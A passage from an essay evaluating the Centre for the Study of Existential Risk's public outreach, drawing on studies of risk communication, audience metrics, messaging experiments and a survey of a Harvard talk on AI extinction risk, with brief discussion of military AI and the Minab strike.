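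Later writers are no less worried. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls the integration of AI into nuclear command and communications the most serious long-term risk from military AI. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that both AI safety researchers and military ethicists have underestimated autonomous cyber attackers. Both works discuss what could happen and do not provide evidence that the danger has grown.

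The 2026 war in Iran provides a different kind of evidence, though it concerns conventional weapons. On 28 February a strike hit a school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American airstrike and a war crime. Bloomberg reported that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site. It also reported that the Pentagon had used outdated data and satellite images, as Kalinin (2026) recounted in *Провал разведки и технологий* for the Ukrainian magazine Focus. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. By late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so AI's role remained unresolved.

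If Bloomberg's account is correct, the strike resembles the chapter's case of leaders who act on false information. American officials also cite human decision-making as the safeguard for nuclear weapons, but that safeguard fails if the human relies on the same bad data as the machine. The comparison is limited because a nuclear launch involves different people and procedures from a conventional strike in a fast air campaign.

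Maas and colleagues expected that prominent failures might slow the adoption of military AI. After Minab, the US command responsible for the region tightened its targeting procedures but expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Whether this will help is uncertain. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians.

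The chapter recommends open dialogue and arms control between rivals to lower the nuclear risk. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) note that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026. But Kritski and Almeida see AI as a fundamentally different problem from nuclear weapons, because its capabilities are hard to measure and change extremely fast.

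## What the events were for and what is known of their effect

CSER set out its aims in reports published roughly every six months. These cover its outreach in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what it wanted from the festivals. In September 2019, CSER named three goals: studying existential risk (understanding), developing strategies to reduce it (impact), and fostering a global community of "academics, technologists and policy-makers" to work on it (field-building). CSER listed its dealings with governments and companies under impact, and its public engagement under field-building.

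This is a slightly odd place for public engagement, because the general public isn't part of that community, but it makes more sense if some of the audience might join it. In late 2018 CSER said it supported a student reading group on AI safety because it hoped the group would lead master's and PhD students to consider careers in the area. The 2024 and 2025 festival events, about researchers' own paths into the field and about careers, fit the same aim. But recruitment can't explain all of CSER's public engagement, which in 2019 consisted mostly of articles, interviews and broadcasts, many for very general audiences, such as a short piece in the Daily Mirror on the malicious use of AI.

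The festivals' managers had different aims from CSER's. Ariel Retik, who managed the Festival of Ideas in 2018, said in the University of Cambridge's announcement that it aimed to challenge received ideas, share research with the public and encourage an exchange of ideas between researchers and their audience. David Cain, manager of the 2026 Cambridge Festival, told Cambridge Edition that universities have a responsibility to open up knowledge "to public scrutiny and debate". An event would meet these aims even if the audience argued with CSER's speakers and left unconvinced, but that outcome would do little to enlarge the field.

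### Outreach as a research subject

In January 2020 CSER hired Lara Mani, who was later a panellist at the 2023 book launch, to find out what outreach achieves. Her tasks were to gather evidence on different ways of presenting global risk and to study how better knowledge of it can lead to action. Her post was part of a project called A Science of Global Risk, which also employed Catherine Richards and Clarissa Rios Rojas, who later co-edited *The Era of Global Risk* with others. The funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, expected the project to produce two books, papers, policy reports and media outputs for the wider public. One of the project's three strands was to build what CSER called a "user community" for the research.

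Mani had already worked on this problem with volcanoes. In an interview for CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020), she said she noticed during her PhD that people who prepare communities for disasters often use creative teaching methods but have very little evidence that these work. She therefore designed a video game for the Caribbean island of St Vincent, where the volcano La Soufrière is active, and tested it there in 2015. Players find their home on a model of the island, watch reconstructions of the 1902 and 1979 eruptions, and learn about ash fall, volcanic mudflows and fast-moving currents of hot gas and rock.

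Mani, Cole and Stewart (2016), in *Using video games for volcanic hazard education and communication*, reported the first results. The trial involved 126 students from 13 secondary schools and 25 adults. They answered 12 open-ended questions before their session and a reworded version immediately afterwards. Among the players with usable results, the average score rose by 8.3 percentage points for 65 students and 9.3 points for 23 adults. Because a person who already knows a lot has less room to improve, Mani and colleagues also calculated a learning gain:

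Learning gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (100 − score before)

On average, students learned about 9% of what they had not known at the start, and adults about 11%. More than nine in ten players improved at least a little.

This is decent evidence that people learn something from such a session, but weak evidence that the game itself teaches them. Some of the students also heard a talk about volcanoes, and the only comparison group was eight students who heard the talk and did not play. That is too few to show whether a game teaches more than a talk, which would be useful for CSER to know because its festival events have been talks and discussions. The quiz also measured only knowledge, so it doesn't show whether anyone went on to prepare for an eruption.

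La Soufrière then erupted in 2020–21, and Mani worked with Caribbean partners to evaluate the official communications campaign, according to *Lara Mani*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy. Pandemic restrictions had forced the campaign to rely on social media, television and radio. The researchers surveyed the island in August 2021 and found that radio had been the most important way of reaching people overall, but word of mouth mattered more in the communities most exposed to the volcano. The Red Cross and local preparedness groups passed information to vulnerable residents and helped to coordinate evacuations. The researchers thought the campaign had probably missed many elderly people, children, and people with low literacy or little internet access.

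At CSER, Mani turned to Intelligence Rising, a game in which four to twelve people play politicians, their AI advisers and the heads of technology companies for about four hours. Each round represents two years of competition to develop AI. Mani wanted to know whether the game draws players into discussing AI safety and whether it affects their later decisions. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the organisers evaluate it through surveys before and after play, observation during the game and facilitators' assessments. Facilitators believe it has shown players how complex and uncertain AI governance is, but this is their judgement rather than a measured change. The players have included AI PhD students and staff at leading AI companies, who know far more about the subject than most festival visitors.

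Mani also wanted to study how well the public understands global catastrophic risks, how people feel about them and whether they think the risks could affect their daily lives. She considered this an essential first step because choosing an effective message requires knowing what the audience already believes. She is now an assistant research professor at CSER and still studies the public, along with policymakers, civil society and industry, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Lara Mani*.

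### Counting the audience

CSER used much simpler measures of its own public work. In its reports from late 2018 to early 2020, it counted website visitors, newsletter subscribers and social media followers.

| Report | Website visitors | Newsletter subscribers | Twitter followers | Facebook followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSER, late 2018 | 53,726 since August 2017 | 6,394 | 5,184 | 2,049 |
| CSER, April 2019 | 14,000 in 90 days | 6,602 | 6,343 | 2,208 |
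| CSER, September 2019 | 11,243 in two months | 6,942 | 7,842 | 2,537 |
| CSER, February 2020 | 12,202 in two months | Over 7,000 | 8,542 | 2,701 |

The Twitter following grew by about 65% over this period and the newsletter by around 10%. The media reached far more people than either. Articles by three CSER researchers for the BBC had over 1.5 million views, and the Daily Mirror piece had over 100,000 readers.

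The festivals barely appear in these reports. CSER's September 2019 list of upcoming events leaves out the festival discussion on AI on 16 October, and its highlights for that autumn include three lectures in its own public series but no festival event. The festival seems to have been a minor part of its outreach, at least in 2019. For the summer of 2021, CSER (2022) mentioned "three well-attended panels" without saying how many people came. No attendance figure or audience survey is known for any of its festival events.

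Even complete attendance figures would not show whether the events persuaded anyone. A visitor to a website may leave after a few seconds, a subscriber may have agreed with CSER for years, and the same person may be counted in all four columns of the table. Growth in the figures is no better as evidence of persuasion, since news about AI or the climate could bring people to the website whatever CSER did. The closest the reports come to describing an effect is their account of a podcast on climate change as an existential risk, which people played over 4,750 times and a few local groups met to discuss. But CSER says this discussion took place in the existential risk community, whose members needed little persuading to take the subject seriously.

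CSER had better evidence of the effect of its policy work. It commented on a draft of the EU's ethics guidelines for AI and later reported that the final version reflected its advice. Anyone can partly check this by comparing the two versions. A similar check for an event would be to ask the audience the same questions before and after it.

### Whether talk of extinction makes people passive

A common objection to this kind of outreach is that it frightens people into doing nothing. If the danger is enormous and one person's contribution is tiny, any effort can seem pointless.

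Research on climate change gives this some support. In an article on the website Resilience, researchers who had compared several kinds of climate message reported that "doom and gloom" changed neither people's beliefs about climate change nor their support for climate policies, and that it backfired for behaviour that took more effort. The exercises that worked best for beliefs and policy support were writing a letter to future generations explaining what one was doing about the climate, and thinking about the consequences of climate change for one's own region.

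*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) provides similar evidence about AI. It describes a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper attributes this to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and finding nothing in their own lives to connect with extinction. However, the result does not show that messages about existential risk make people passive, because many of those who were not mobilised might have done nothing anyway.

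S. J. Beard answers this objection with the idea of existential hope. Beard accepts that the risk is real but argues that it is only one way of looking at the future. Humanity may be the first species on Earth able to imagine its own annihilation, and also the first able to shape its future to avoid it. According to CSER's summary of a talk, Beard believes that focusing on these opportunities, rather than on the anxieties of risk, helps people see what needs to change and find their own way to contribute. Beard describes this as a long process that builds on the work of earlier "dreamers, engineers, and activists".

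This argument is about how people respond, so an experiment could test it. The climate results support only part of it. The letter to future generations is close to what Beard has in mind, because the writers describe their own part in shaping the future. But thinking about climate damage in one's own region makes the danger feel closer, which isn't hopeful. Perhaps tone matters less than whether people can see how the problem concerns them and what they could do about it. If so, the careers talk had an advantage over the hopeful publicity for the 2023 launch, because it gave at least part of the audience a definite next step.

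Hope also has a drawback if it makes speakers play down bad news. In July 2021, at CSER's online panel *Doom and Doubt*, Beard and two colleagues discussed the related difficulty of talking frankly about worst cases and researchers' own doubts and confusions without making the risks seem unimportant. Speakers may sound unconvincing if they admit all the uncertainty, but hiding it gives the audience less to scrutinise.

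### Whether it distracts from AI's present harms

Critics of existential-risk research also say that warnings about a future catastrophe draw attention away from the harm AI does now, for example through biased decisions. This claim is easier to test, and in 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments on it, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

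This is strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction must displace fear of discrimination. It is weaker evidence about institutions. A newspaper has limited space, a parliament has limited time, and a funder can't spend the same money on two problems. Existential risk could crowd out other subjects in these institutions even if no reader became less concerned about them, and an experiment with headlines can't settle whether it does.

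Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER and Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre gave another reply to the objection in a 2019 article, which CSER listed among its publications. They called the divide between near-term and long-term concerns about AI a mistake, because the two are connected. The festival discussion that the two centres held later that year fits this view, since its advertised subjects were ethics, trust and humanity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* goes further and recommends that campaigners concentrate on everyday concerns such as employment and mental health, to create public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. Present harms would then get more public attention than extinction, but critics might complain instead that campaigners were using those harms as a means to something else.

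### From an online survey to a lecture hall

In all these experiments, people read whatever the researchers showed them, whereas a festival audience has chosen the event, often from hundreds of others. The closest available comparison to a festival event is a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

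About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the average estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The estimates assumed that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The result depended on how much people already knew.

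| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it means little. The rise among newcomers is more convincing, though still based on a small group. An hour is too short for outside events to explain much of it. But some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and 40 others answered only the first survey. Soares also had an obvious interest in the result. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later or asked what they had done since.

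Kestin and Soares interpret the audience's increased confidence as a further sign that people had updated their beliefs. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had known only a little. But people can become more confident without understanding a subject better, especially after an hour with one persuasive speaker. It isn't obvious that this was a success by the Cambridge Festival's standard of public scrutiny.

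The Harvard audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll, so there was little room to increase concern. Over 80% were at least moderately familiar with the arguments, and the newcomers, whose views changed most, were a small minority.

CSER's festival audiences may have been more mixed. A free university festival attracts people with general interests, and the 2025 careers talk was open to anyone aged 12 or over. If the Harvard pattern holds, a more mixed audience would change its views more. But Soares argued for one conclusion about one danger, while the panel at the 2023 launch covered volcanoes, nuclear weapons and AI under a hopeful heading, so it is unclear which belief to expect to change, or in which direction. The Hoes and Gilardi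 result probably applies better to CSER's events, because there is no obvious reason why people who choose to hear about catastrophe would care less about present harms. But the participants in that study read a few headlines, and an hour's discussion could have a larger or different effect.

CSER could measure the effect of its festival events at little cost, since it already surveys players before and after Intelligence Rising and could do the same at a festival. To learn whether knowledge leads to action, it would also need to contact people some months later and compare them with visitors to a different talk. For a careers event, it could simply count how many of the audience went on to study or work in the field.
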